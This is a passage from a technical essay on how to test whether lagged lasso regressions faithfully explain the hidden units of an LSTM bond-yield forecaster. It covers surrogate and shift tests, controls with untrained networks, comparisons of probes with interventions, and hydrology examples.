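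The study's fit may still be real, and the regression might well pass a stronger test. Market variables move together, so 158 of them contain fewer independent movements than 158 separate random walks and have fewer chances of an accidental fit. Many are also bond prices and interest rates, which have a real connection to the yield that the network received.

Phillips (1996) objects to the word "spurious", arguing in *Spurious Regression Unmasked* that these regressions are valid models of trending data because they represent one drifting series in terms of others. On this view, a LagLasso regression could be a good summary of a signal's path between 1999 and 2017. But a different set of drifting variables could summarise the same path, so the selected variables would be little evidence of what the unit responds to.

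An accidental fit also tends to select many variables. *LASSO Inference for High Dimensional Predictive Regressions* (2024) points out that when one random walk is regressed on others, the weights approach random values rather than zero. This conflicts with the lasso's assumption that only a few weights matter. The LSTM's hidden and cell states apparently needed more than 80 variables each, which fits this pattern, although a very weak penalty would also select many variables.

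### Mouse neurons and cryptocurrency prices

Neuroscientists who relate neural activity to outside variables have the same problem. Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, deliberately looked for an absurd result in a public dataset of about 40,000 neurons from 58 mice. At the 5% level, the firing rates of 70.5% of the neurons correlated significantly with the price of Bitcoin during the recording, and 68.8% correlated with the price of Ethereum. About a third were still significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

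Meijer also correlated the neurons with a series of random numbers, much as Nunes and colleagues had done with their signals. Only 4.9% of the neurons showed a significant correlation, almost exactly the expected rate. Slow trends caused most of the correlations with cryptocurrency prices, and the number of these correlations dropped sharply when Meijer filtered the trends out of the prices. The comparison with random numbers alone would have suggested that the mouse neurons tracked the prices.

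*Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) defines a correlation between two time series as a relation that would hold again if the whole experiment were repeated, so the number of time points in one recording is a poor measure of the amount of evidence. Neuroscientists can often record another session, but the bond market's history from 1999 to 2017 cannot be repeated, so tests on a single history like this one have to rely on assumptions in place of repeats.

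### Comparisons that keep the slow drift

A fairer test replaces the white noise with surrogate series, artificial data that keep a series' own persistence but break its link with other series. It is usually best to make surrogates of the internal signal and leave the outside variables alone, since this preserves all the relations among those variables. The procedure is:

```
1  fit the real signal, choosing the penalty by a fixed rule,
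   and record the error
2  make a surrogate of the signal
3  repeat the whole fit, including the choice of penalty,
   and record the error
4  repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 surrogate errors
5  p = (1 + number of surrogate errors no larger than the real one) / 1000
```

The regression fails the test if its error on the real signal lies well inside the range of its errors on the surrogates. For example, if the real variables explain 99% of the signal but also explain between 98% and 99.5% of most surrogates, the fit could easily have arisen by chance.

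Surrogates differ in what they keep, and two other tests do without them:

| Test | What it keeps | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Circular shift | The signal's values and nearly all its daily movements | Its alignment with the outside variables |
| Phase randomisation | The strength of slow and fast movements | Their timing, and any jumps or silent periods |
| Block shuffling | Movements within each block | Trends longer than a block |
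| Simulated random walks | Persistence, as far as the model captures it | Any link with the real market |
| Daily changes | Relations over a few days | Slow relations, both real and accidental |
| Later held-out period | The real data in their real order | The overlap in time between fitting and testing |

Harris tried several such tests on simulated data. Each simulation had ten neurons with slowly drifting activity over 200 trials, plus a behavioural variable generated independently of them. This variable either switched between two values in blocks or drifted continuously. An ordinary significance test falsely found a relation in all 1,000 simulations.

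In a circular shift, the analyst moves the signal by a random number of days, more than the lag window and the unit's memory, and attaches the part that runs off the end to the beginning. The 10-year yield was much lower in 2017 than in 1999, so a signal that follows it would jump where the two ends meet. The outside variables have no jump on that day, so they fit the shifted signal badly, which makes the real fit look better than it is. In Harris's simulations, circular shifts produced far more false positives than linear shifts, which don't join the ends.

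The linear shift compares the middle part of one series with shifted stretches of the other. With the study's 4,779 days, an analyst could take the middle 3,001 days of the signal and shift the outside variables by up to 889 days in either direction, which gives 1,779 alignments, including the true one. The fit is significant at the 5% level if at most 43 of the other alignments fit as well as the true one. In a plot of the error against the shift, a real relation should produce a clear dip near zero shift, while an accidental fit tends to give a curve that is flat, slopes steadily or dips in several places.

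In Harris's simulations, this test gave false positives in fewer than 3% of cases and detected real relations in 100% of the block simulations and 89% of the continuous ones. It also reduced the share of neurons with significant correlations in Meijer's data from 70% to 4.2%. The test is guaranteed to control false positives only if at least one of the series is stationary. Bond yields may not be, so the test is safer on their daily changes.

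**Phase randomisation** splits the signal into waves with a Fourier transform, keeps the size of each wave, gives it a random starting point and adds the waves up again to make a surrogate. The surrogate always ends near the value where it began, unlike a trending signal. The mismatch between the original's start and end values becomes fast movement throughout the surrogate, which makes the surrogate too hard to fit. Harris again found many more false positives with this method than with the linear shift.

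The method has another drawback for an LSTM. If a unit is inactive for months, its surrogate would still be about equally active throughout. The real signal might then stand out from its surrogates because of its inactive periods rather than any relation to the market.

Block shuffling cuts the signal into blocks and puts them in random order. Twelve blocks of 250 days preserve movements within a year but destroy the long trend, which is the main source of accidental fits, and add up to eleven jumps. The shuffled signals therefore tend to fit worse than the original even when the original fit is accidental, so the test gives too many false positives. In the extreme case, each block is one day long, which is ordinary shuffling. Meijer found 41.5% of neurons significant with that method. Longer blocks keep more of the trend but allow few possible orders. Three blocks of 1,000 days have only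 six, including the original, so the p-value can never be below 1/6. Block methods work better on daily changes, which have less trend to destroy.

**Simulated random walks.** This test needs no join, and it addresses the weakness of the Gaussian check most directly. The simplest version replaces each outside variable with a random walk, or with an autoregression that has the same persistence. But independent random walks make the test too strict, because real market variables move together. To preserve this co-movement, the analyst can draw days at random from the data, take the changes in all variables on each drawn day, and add them up into new series. The analyst then has to recalculate moving averages and spreads from the simulated yields.

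With a neural network, unlike a mouse, the analyst can also simulate many artificial yield series, run each through the trained network and regress the resulting signals on the real outside variables. These surrogate signals have the memory, flattening and silent periods that the network itself produces, but no link with the market. This resembles the method that Harris found most reliable, which redraws a variable by the same random rule that the experimenter used to create it. But nobody knows the rule behind real bond yields, so the test's reliability depends on how well the analyst's model simulates them.

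Regressing the signal's daily changes on those of the outside variables removes most of the slow drift. In Granger and Newbold's simulations, this reduced false positives to between 2% and 10%. They also cite a regression of British consumption on the money stock and other spending for 1947 to 1962, whose corrected R² fell from 0.99 in levels to −0.03 in changes.

The bond study's regressions would probably keep some of their fit if they were run on daily changes. Bond futures and yields react to the same news on the same day, and at least two of the three units followed the yield for most of the period. Variables that change once a month would have little chance of being selected, because their daily changes are almost all zero. Regressions on daily changes could also miss a real relation that develops over months, so Granger and Newbold suggest fitting both levels and changes and interpreting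 the results together.

Ordinary significance tests can still be unreliable when each series is replaced by its step-to-step changes. Harris used a related method, subtracting from each series what its previous value predicts, and still found too many false positives because the simulated series contained sudden shifts. An LSTM unit that switches on and off may behave similarly.

The analyst can test the regression on a later period that was held out. For example, the analyst fits it on the first 2,400 days, leaves a gap, and measures the error on the days after the gap, using only the first 2,400 days to standardise the variables and choose the penalty. If the fit was accidental, the signal and the outside variables will often stop moving together, and the error may then exceed that of always predicting the signal's average from the first period.

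Two unrelated series can keep drifting in the same direction for years, so a regression fitted to the earlier period may predict the later one even without a real relation. When Harris predicted later trials from earlier ones, the false positive rate was 1% for the variable that switched in blocks but 61% for the one that drifted continuously. The held-out error should therefore be compared with the held-out errors of surrogates, not just with that of a constant guess. A failure to predict the later period is also harder to interpret for an LSTM, because later yields may reach levels at which the gates behave differently, which would change even a real relation.

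### The untrained-network control

Passing all of these tests would show that the signal is related to the market. That relation could still have nothing to do with training, because a unit that copied the yield could also pass them.

An LSTM with random weights makes a good comparison. If its weights are small and its constants are zero, all its gates stay near σ(0), which is 0.5, and tanh is almost a straight line. With w for the random weight on the input, each unit is then approximately

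```
c(t) = 0.5 c(t−1) + 0.5 w x(t)
h(t) = 0.5 c(t)
```

The untrained one-unit network with a = 0.5 produces a slightly smoothed copy of its input. If the yield has a correlation of 0.999 from one day to the next, the unit's signal has a correlation of about ±0.9997 with the current yield. Any variables that explain the yield will therefore explain this signal almost equally well, including the long bond future and the swap rates that had large weights in the bond study.

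The control uses perhaps a hundred untrained LSTMs, each with three units like the trained network and its own random weights. The analyst feeds them the same yields and applies the same regression to their signals. The lag window, the rule for choosing the penalty and the treatment of the state between sequences must match those used for the trained network. The analyst should compare the selected variables and lags as well as the error.

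If the trained and untrained units have similar errors and similar lists, the fit is evidence about bond yields but not about training. If the regression for a trained unit uses lags or variables that it rarely uses for untrained units, training has probably changed the information the unit carries. A larger error can also be informative, because a unit that has learned to respond only at certain yields may be harder to explain than one that copies the yield.

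Nunes and colleagues do not report a control with untrained networks. Such a control would also help test whether a unit needs training to fall silent at low yields, as one of theirs did. Untrained units with small weights should not do this, but units with larger random weights might, because their gates can close when the yield is low. The analyst should therefore include some untrained networks whose weights are as large as those of the trained one. If many of them also have a unit that falls silent at low yields, this behavior does not require training.

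## Whether the regression describes what the network computes

A regression can pass the tests against chance, and differ from the regressions for untrained networks, without being faithful. Those tests measure how a signal relates to the outside variables. Faithfulness depends on how the network calculates the signal, and that calculation does not use the outside variables.

### A near-perfect fit to a variable the network never receives

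Suppose that a unit copies its input, so that s = x, and that x has a variance of one. An outside variable z equals x plus independent noise with a variance of 0.01. A regression of s on z then gives

```
weight on z = cov(s, z) / var(z)               = 1 / 1.01 = 0.99
R²          = cov(s, z)² / ( var(s) var(z) )   = 1 / 1.01 = 0.99
```

The variable z plays no part in producing s, although most analysts would be pleased with this fit. Changing z while x stays fixed leaves s unchanged. If the analyst adds x to the regression, x gets a weight of 1 and z gets zero. A lasso with any penalty γ below 1 also drops z. It gives x a weight of 1 − γ, which leaves a residual of γx. The standardised x and z have a correlation of 0.995, so the residual's covariance with z is 0.995γ, just under the penalty.

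The argument applies to any recurrent network with fixed weights and a fixed starting state, because such a network's signal depends only on its inputs. It would still apply to the bond network if that network were retrained daily, because its training data, like its inputs, consisted only of 10-year yields.

An outside variable can still affect the signal indirectly. If the European Central Bank raises its lending rate, bond yields may rise, and the network will respond to the higher yields. A regression of the signal on the lending rate then describes the bond market and the network together and cannot separate their contributions. Other variables, such as a swap rate, may get a weight only because they respond to the same news as the yield.

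The long lists of selected variables, which Nunes and colleagues took as a sign that the signals are complex, could also arise because the variables are noisy copies of the same input. If the noise in z has a variance of 0.1, z alone explains 91% of the copied input. Ten such variables with independent noise together explain 99%, because their average has less noise, and eighty explain 99.9%. Each additional copy improves the reconstruction a little, so the regression can select many variables even for a unit that only copies its input.

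### How the excluded yield could return

The network that Nunes and colleagues analysed received only the 10-year yield, and they removed that yield from the regression. This works only if no variable calculated from the yield remains in it. The variable list in the appendix of Nunes's thesis, which has the same 159 entries as the bond study's data, contains nine indicators based on the 10-year yield alone. Six are moving averages over 5 to 200 days, and three are differences between such averages.

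The list also contains six spreads between the 10-year yield and another yield that is itself a candidate. The 30-year yield and its spread, which together give back the excluded yield exactly, are therefore only one of six such pairs:

| Spread in the list | Yield needed to recover the euro 10-year yield |
|---|---|
| Euro 10-year and 30-year | Euro 30-year |
| Euro 2-year and 10-year | Euro 2-year |
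| Euro 3-month and 10-year | Euro 3-month |
| US and euro 10-year | US 10-year |
| Euro and Japanese 10-year | Japanese 10-year |
| Euro and UK 10-year | UK 10-year |

Neither the paper nor the thesis mentions this. It follows from the definitions in the list if Nunes calculated the spreads from the listed yields, as the entries indicate. The order of subtraction does not matter, because the spread's coefficient can be positive or negative.

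Besides the 30-year yield and its spread, the lasso selected the UK 10-year yield and the euro–UK spread, so it may have reconstructed the yield from either pair or both. The penalty would hardly have prevented this. At the strength that the printed formula implies, a total weight of 1 adds less than 0.0002 to the objective, while leaving the signal entirely unexplained adds 0.5. A near-perfect fit was therefore possible from the start for any unit that followed the yield.

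### Own inputs as the baseline

Also removing the spreads and averages would help only a little, because the 10-year swap rate and the future on 10-year German bonds are close substitutes for the yield. An analyst who kept removing substitutes would end up with few financial variables.

A more informative test includes the network's own inputs. The analyst fits the signal on lags of those inputs, then on lags of the outside variables, then on both together, and compares the errors on days not used for fitting. Suppose the network's inputs explain 98% of the signal, the outside variables 97%, and both together 98.1%. The outside variables then add only 0.1 percentage points to what the inputs explain, so almost all of their 97% is information about the yield.

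If the outside variables noticeably improve the fit, either the improvement is due to chance or the regression on the network's own inputs missed something, since the network never received the outside variables. The regression's lag window may be too short, in which case a 200-day average can stand in for older inputs. Or the signal may be a nonlinear function of the inputs that an outside variable happens to resemble.

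A unit that is silent at low yields shows how this happens. Let s equal x when x is positive and zero otherwise, which is the same as

```
s = ½ x + ½ |x|
```

If x is normally distributed with mean zero, a regression on x alone explains 73% of the signal. Suppose an index of market volatility is high whenever yields are far from their average in either direction, so that it closely follows |x|. Adding the index raises the fit to nearly 100%, with equal weights on the yield and the index. A reader would naturally conclude that the unit responds to volatility, although it responds only to the yield and switches off when the yield is low. Adding a column that equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise would explain the unit completely, and the index would then add nothing to the fit.

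### What a match with outside variables can show

Nunes and colleagues could defend searching for correlations with outside variables without claiming that the network uses them. A yield mixes several influences, and a unit might isolate one of them. The name of an outside variable could then describe the unit better than the name of its input.

For example, let each day's input be a slow economic factor z plus unrelated noise, each with a variance of one. The input on any single day shares half of its variance with z. Now take the one-unit network with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, which averages its recent inputs:

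```
h(t) = 0.9 h(t−1) + 0.1 x(t)

variance of the noise in h = 0.1² / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.053
R² between h and z         = 1 / 1.053         = 0.95
```

The second line assumes that z hardly changes within the unit's memory. The unit follows z much more closely than its input does, even though it never receives z, so calling it a tracker of the slow factor would be true and useful. If untrained units did not do the same, we would also learn something about training.

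To support such a claim, a signal would have to match an outside variable better than the current input does. Nunes and colleagues do not report this comparison. Their best-known example suggests the opposite, because the level of the yield itself easily describes the periods when unit 1 fell silent.

Outside variables can also serve simply as labels. A portfolio manager may find it helpful to know that one unit usually moves with long-dated bonds, whatever the mechanism. The label holds only as long as the market relation behind it does. If the bond future stopped moving with the 10-year yield, the unit would still follow the yield.

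Nunes describes the relations in the thesis as "correlation-based" and proposes testing for Granger causality next. A variable passes that test if its past values improve predictions of a series beyond what the series' own past provides. The test would not show whether the network uses the variable. If gold prices moved one day before yields, they would help predict a unit that copied the yield, so gold would pass even if it were not an input to the network.

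### Constant weights and switching units

Replacing the outside variables with the network's own inputs removes one source of error, but a lagged regression still gives each input a constant weight. For the unit that is silent at low yields, the regression gives x a weight of 0.5. The true response is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is silent, so the estimated weight is wrong every day, despite an R² of 0.73.

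In an LSTM, the gates show when the response changes, so an analyst can split the days by the value of the unit's input or forget gate and fit a separate regression to each group. For more flexibility, the analyst can multiply each lagged input by the gate's value and add the products as extra columns. The weights then depend on the gate's value, as they do in the network.

Information processing capacity, which Dambre and colleagues introduced in 2012, measures how much of a network's state is linear in its lagged inputs. It comes from reservoir computing, a field in which researchers usually leave the recurrent part of a network untrained and fit only a linear output. The procedure is:

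```
1  feed the network a long series of independent random inputs u(t),
   uniform between −1 and 1
2  calculate a target from past inputs, such as u(t−3) or u(t) u(t−1)
3  regress the target on all of the network's states;
   the R² is the capacity for this target
4  repeat for many targets that are uncorrelated with each other,
   and add up the capacities
```

*Opportunities in Quantum Reservoir Computing and Extreme Learning Machines* (2021) describes the usual targets as products of Legendre polynomials of present and past inputs. The first three polynomials are u, (3u² − 1)/2 and (5u³ − 3u)/2, which are uncorrelated for uniformly distributed inputs. *Dynamical phase transitions in quantum reservoir computing* (2021) separates the total into a linear part, from targets of degree 1, and a nonlinear part, from targets of higher degree.

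*Efficiently and Reliably Measuring Information Processing Capacity in Dynamical Systems via Kernels* (2026) explains that total capacity cannot exceed the number of states. A network reaches this limit if its states are linearly independent and the influence of old inputs fades. A three-unit LSTM has three hidden and three cell values, so its total capacity is at most six. If its degree-1 capacities add up to 4.5, three quarters of the state is linear in the lagged inputs.

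For a single unit, the linear capacity equals the R² of a regression on all lags of the random input, so it is the best fit that a lagged linear regression could achieve under those conditions. Even a pure switch, a unit that outputs 1 for every positive input and −1 for every negative one, has a linear capacity of 0.75. Degree 3 adds another 0.11 and degree 5 adds 0.04. A good linear fit is therefore weak evidence that a unit does not switch.

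The measurement needs a long series. With six states and 3,000 time steps, an unrelated target has an average R² of 0.002 by chance, and a thousand such targets would add 2 to a total that cannot exceed six. With an artificial network, the analyst can easily avoid this error by generating a million inputs.

The answer also depends on the inputs, which is a harder problem. The 2025 paper *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks* studied echo state networks, a common kind of reservoir, and found that they moved from linear to nonlinear processing depending on the spread of the inputs and the strength of the recurrent weights. The boundary was sharper in larger networks. Unlike random inputs, bond yields also stay high or low for years, and this can leave a unit on one side of its switch for a long time. Capacity is therefore a useful description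 of the network in general, but the analyst should also compare a linear and a nonlinear regression on real yields to learn how the network behaves on them.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Researchers who study language models have argued about a similar problem for years. Their usual tool is a probe, a simple model that predicts a property, such as the tense of a sentence, from a network's internal signals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for analysing neural networks, summarises the current view that high accuracy means the signals contain information about the property, but that probing alone does not show that the network depends on it.

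A probe runs the regression in the opposite direction from LagLasso, predicting an outside variable from the network's units, and it can give a different answer. Suppose one unit carries A + 0.1B and another carries A, where A and B are unrelated and have equal variance. B accounts for about 1% of the first unit's variance, so a lasso on that unit may drop it. A probe on both units can recover B perfectly from their difference. A small weight in a LagLasso regression therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks information about that variable.

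In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviews the limitations of probes. Even networks with random weights contain a lot of decodable information, so a probe's accuracy needs a baseline. A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this by training the probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. Belinkov considers the main limitation to be that researchers train the probe separately from the network, so its success doesn't show that the network uses the same information.

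Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with bidirectional LSTMs trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one version only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on its last hidden state still identified the tense of new sentences 78.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the network was trained on the same amount of ordinary data, the probe was right 80.4% of the time.

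Much of this information came from the inputs. The networks started from word vectors pretrained on large amounts of text. In a related experiment, starting from random word vectors reduced the probe's accuracy on tense from 74.6% to 63.0%. The bond study is closely similar, because a yield also already contains a great deal of economic information, and a unit can pass this on whether or not it is necessary for the forecasts.

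Probes can also miss what a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects and swapped parts of their internal signals between images. In the middle layers, swapping the parts that represented the objects changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but swapping them no longer affected the answer.

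### Interventions in networks that solve puzzles

Finding out whether a network uses information requires changing that information and seeing what happens to the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* discusses one such method, amnesic probing, which removes whatever a probe has identified and measures the effect on behaviour. According to this 2026 paper, later research has added the requirements that the intervention should remove all of the targeted information and leave unrelated information alone.

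Some of the clearest results for recurrent networks come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network built from LSTM layers that keep a separate cell state for each square of the board. They trained linear probes to predict, from a square's cell state, the direction in which the player would next push a box off that square. They also trained probes for the player's own movements.

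These future moves resemble outside variables because the network does not receive them as inputs. But a good probe might be able to compute them directly from the board, so Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, which is equivalent to the own-input baseline. The probes on the cell state did far better, which shows that the network had transformed its input into a form from which a linear model could decode the plan.

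They then changed the plan in levels with a short and a long route by adding the probe's weights for particular moves to the cell state, to push the network towards the long route. When they did this in the third layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of the levels about its own path, compared with 27.8% when they used random weights of similar size. For levels about the path of a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The results with random weights varied widely for the player's path, but the difference is large.

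*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a tougher test on difficult standard levels. The probes were linear regressions with the same kind of penalty as the lasso. The F1 score in the table combines missed and false detections and has a maximum of 100.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Interventions that changed the action as intended |
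|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the player will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the player will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The box directions were both the easiest to predict and the most influential. Among the other directions, ease of prediction was a poor guide to influence. The probe for the next box scored 20 points higher than the probe for the next target, but intervening on it was hardly more effective.

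The low figure for the player's direction may not contradict Bush and colleagues, because the tests differ. Bush and colleagues intervened over whole episodes in levels designed to offer two routes, while Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change single moves in levels where many alternatives are bad. When Taufeeque and colleagues counted an intervention as successful if any of the other directions worked, the figure rose to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the player. A low score can therefore mean either that the network does not use the information or that it corrected a change that would have led to a bad move.

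In a follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each with one value per square, and 59 of them represent paths. Erasing the memory of these 59 from one step to the next cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels, to match the number of other channels, cut the share by 41.3%. They also identified the weights that extend a path from one square to the next. Multiplying those weights by 1.4 enabled a network trained on 10×10 boards to solve a 40×40 level. This is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than any fit, because the description predicted what a change to the network would do.

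Other recurrent networks are less cooperative. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by repeatedly updating two states. Linear probes detected violations of the Sudoku rules with about 88% accuracy. Rodrigues and Kang then removed the direction that each probe had found. With w for the probe's weights, scaled to length one, the state z becomes

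```
z − (z·w) w
```

The effect was no greater than that of removing random directions. But the state as a whole mattered, since erasing the slower of the two at every step reduced the accuracy of the filled-in cells by 19.3%.

The two kinds of evidence differed more on the mazes. Probes predicted whether the path was valid with 95.7% accuracy from the slower state and 92.1% from the faster one. But when Rodrigues and Kang replaced the faster state with one from another maze, from the fourth step onwards, the rate of valid paths fell by 43% to 56%. Replacing the slower state had little effect until the last step.

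These results show that about 88% accuracy was not enough to find a direction with any special influence. They do not prove that the network ignores the rules of Sudoku. The states have 512 dimensions, and the same information may be available in several directions, so removing one may leave some of it in place.

### Testing the explanation of a forecasting network

A three-unit LSTM has only six state values, which makes interventions easy but limits what they can separate. Six values can hold at most six linearly independent quantities at a time, so they cannot separately encode all of the 80 or more variables that the lasso apparently selected for each state. Any change to the state that raised a probe's estimate of the 30-year yield would also alter its estimates of swap rates and bond futures.

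A sensible first step is to test whether the unit affects the forecasts by replacing its hidden state with its average value and running the network again. If the forecasts barely change, even a perfect description of the unit explains little about them. The test should include periods when the unit is active, since unit 1 in the bond study was close to zero for long periods.

The next test replaces the hidden state with the regression's prediction:

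```
1  run the trained network and store its forecasts
2  fit the regression on earlier days
   and predict the signal on later days
3  rerun the later days with the prediction
   in place of the unit's hidden state
4  record the mean squared change in the forecasts, D(regression)
5  do the same with the unit's average, D(average)
6  share preserved = 1 − D(regression) / D(average)
```

If replacing the unit's signal with its average changes the forecasts by 0.50, and replacing it with the regression's prediction changes them by 0.05, the regression preserves 90% of the unit's contribution. These changes should be measured against the network's own forecasts, not the actual yields. The outside variables contain information that the network lacked, so the altered network might forecast yields better without the explanation being more faithful.

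A high R² does not guarantee an accurate description. Suppose a unit copies the 10-year yield and a regression explains 99% of its variance. The yield has a standard deviation of 1.56 percentage points, so the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 0.156 points. One of Nunes's feedforward networks predicted the next day's yield with a root mean squared error of 0.048 points. A description with errors about three times as large could easily miss the small movements that a short-term forecast depends on.

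Passing the test would show that the description is accurate enough for forecasting, but not that the network uses the selected variables. In the first example, 0.99z could replace s with little effect on the output, although the network never received z.

Changing the inputs measures the network's calculation more directly. The analyst raises the yield on one past day by, say, 0.01 points, reruns the network and divides the change in today's signal by 0.01. Repeating this for each lag gives the weights the network applies to past yields on that date. For the one-unit network, the weights are b, ab, a²b and so on. For an LSTM, they vary from day to day and should all be close to zero if a unit has switched off because yields are low. Small changes measure the response near the actual yields, while larger or longer-lasting changes show where a unit switches.

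Changing an input and rerunning the network could help settle the question of lag 5 in the bond study. If the yield from five days ago has no more influence on the signal than the yields from neighbouring days would suggest, the apparent weekly rhythm comes from the market or from the regression. A regression on the network's own inputs can also predict the effect of each change, so the analyst can check it against the rerun. A regression on outside variables can't predict this, because there is no record of what gold or the bond future would have cost if yields had been different.

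## Other methods for finding which variables and lags matter

LSTM-LagLasso searches for outside variables that move with a single internal signal. An analyst may instead want to know, for example, whether the whole state contains information about a variable, how the network updates its state, or which past inputs produced a particular forecast. Other methods suit these questions better, although some require a different network.

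### Predicting an outside variable from the state

A probe, which predicts an outside variable from the network's states, would need only six regressors for the three-unit bond network.

The largest test of this approach on an LSTM comes from hydrology. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, studied a network that predicts river discharge in 669 British catchments (areas that each drain into a river). Its inputs were a year of daily precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration, plus 21 fixed attributes of each catchment, such as soil and topography. They did not include soil moisture or snow depth.

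Lees and colleagues recorded the network's 64 cell-state values and used them to predict soil moisture at four depths, as well as snow depth. They fitted one regression per target for all catchments together, because they expected the network to store soil moisture in the same way everywhere. The regression was an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties:

```
(1/2n) Σ (error)²  +  αρ Σ |w|  +  ½ α(1 − ρ) Σ w²
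```

They set α to 1 and ρ to 0.15, so the lasso penalty was 0.15 and the ridge penalty 0.85. The ridge part spreads the weight across correlated states, whereas a lasso alone might keep one and drop the rest. This suits a network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages it to store the same information in several places.

The median correlation between predicted and actual soil moisture was 0.85, 0.90 and 0.89 for the upper three layers and 0.77 for the deepest, which reaches from 1 to 2.9 metres. For snow depth it was 0.84. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance, which is 71% for snow depth and ranges from 59% to 81% for the soil layers. Only the layer between 7 and 28 centimetres exceeds 80%. The abstract incorrectly reports these results as R² above 0.8, and the text incorrectly equates the 0.84 with 84% of the variance in snow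 depth.

Correlations also don't reflect constant errors. In unusually wet or dry catchments, the regression followed the rises and falls in soil moisture but got the average level wrong. Either giving each catchment its own intercept or replacing the linear regression with a small neural network largely solved this. For snow, a regression on all 669 catchments set every weight to zero, because few of them get much snow. The published result comes from a regression on the 33 snowiest.

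Lees and colleagues ran two controls on the soil results. One paired the cell states of each catchment with the soil moisture of another, and the other shifted the states by 180 days. They fitted the regression again each time and obtained these correlations:

| Soil layer | Original data | Another catchment's soil | Shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
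| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The drops show that the states contain information about the place and date. But the correlation with the wrong catchment is still high (0.76), so much of the original fit reflects weather and seasons that British catchments share.

Neither control tests whether training created this information. The soil data come from ERA5-Land, a computer model that calculates soil moisture from the weather without using soil measurements directly. A running average of rainfall might therefore predict these data quite well, and the LSTM's states also depend on the weather. Lees and colleagues do not report a regression on the weather inputs or on the states of an untrained network. They repeated the analysis with satellite estimates of soil moisture and found a median correlation of 0.64. The two soil datasets have a median correlation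 of only 0.50 with each other, so even a perfect correlation with either would not show how well the network represents real soil.

The hydrologist Lukas Gudmundsson, one of the paper's two referees, pointed out that the method works only for quantities that someone has already measured or estimated, and asked how many independent signals the 64 states contain. In their reply, *Response to Reviewers for Manuscript*, Lees and colleagues reported that 22 principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the states, account for 80% of the variance. They warned that a state with little variance can still matter if it acts as a switch. They had also often seen a state that counts the time steps since the start of the sequence. If the bond network had such a counter and carried its state over from day to day, a lagged lasso could fit the counter with any trending economic variable.

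Gudmundsson asked whether ordinary regression would do as well, given so much data and so few regressors. Lees and colleagues replied that it performed poorly and predicted a flat line at zero, which they attributed to correlated states. This explanation is doubtful because ordinary regression has the smallest squared error of any linear fit on the data used to fit it, so it cannot do worse there than an elastic net. A flat line suggests a numerical or programming problem. The second, anonymous referee objected to the tone towards traditional hydrological models and asked how accurate the snow data were. In *Response to Reviewers for Manuscript*, Lees and colleagues answered that they knew of no direct check of these data in northern Scotland, where many of the snowy catchments are.

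Later evidence on whether such networks learn physics is mixed. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026) tested PECAN, a network whose cell states must conserve water. The states correlated strongly over time with soil moisture estimates from the SMAP satellite, but the two differed in which parts of the watershed were wettest. Errors in the SMAP estimates may explain some of this difference.

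In *Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations* (2026), a ridge regression recovered soil moisture at measuring stations from the internal states of several models. It worked less well when one of the models ran ten days ahead without new observations, with an average correlation of 0.59. That model's states had drifted from those used to fit the regression. A regression like this can therefore fail when the network runs under new conditions, even if its states still contain the information.

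*HydroTuring* (2026) tests a model's behaviour instead of its internal states. An LSTM for flood forecasting passed five of its 11 physical tests that require only runoff. The network kept runoff within the limits set by rainfall and produced more runoff in wetter catchments, but it failed every test with inputs outside the range of its training data. For example, when snow fell as rain instead, runoff changed by 8.4% of the rain, exceeding the 5% limit. Lees and colleagues studied a different network, but this result still gives a reason to doubt their conclusion that an LSTM has learned a physically realistic mapping, since their evidence consists of correlations under ordinary British weather.

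A probe is better than a lagged lasso for testing whether the network has information about a variable, wherever it is stored. The analyst can also use probes to study timing, by predicting what the variable's value was one day ago, two days ago and so on, and seeing how quickly the accuracy falls. Slowly drifting variables can still produce accidental fits, even with six regressors.

### Networks that keep the variables separate

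An ordinary LSTM mixes all its inputs in every unit. An analyst who is free to choose the network can avoid this by using IMV-LSTM. *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data* (Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin, 2019) introduced this network, which gives each input variable its own hidden state. Each variable's states produce a separate forecast, and the network combines the forecasts using learned weights. If two variables give forecasts of 80 and 120 with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the combined forecast is 90. The weights show which variables mattered, and similar weights over time steps show when they mattered.

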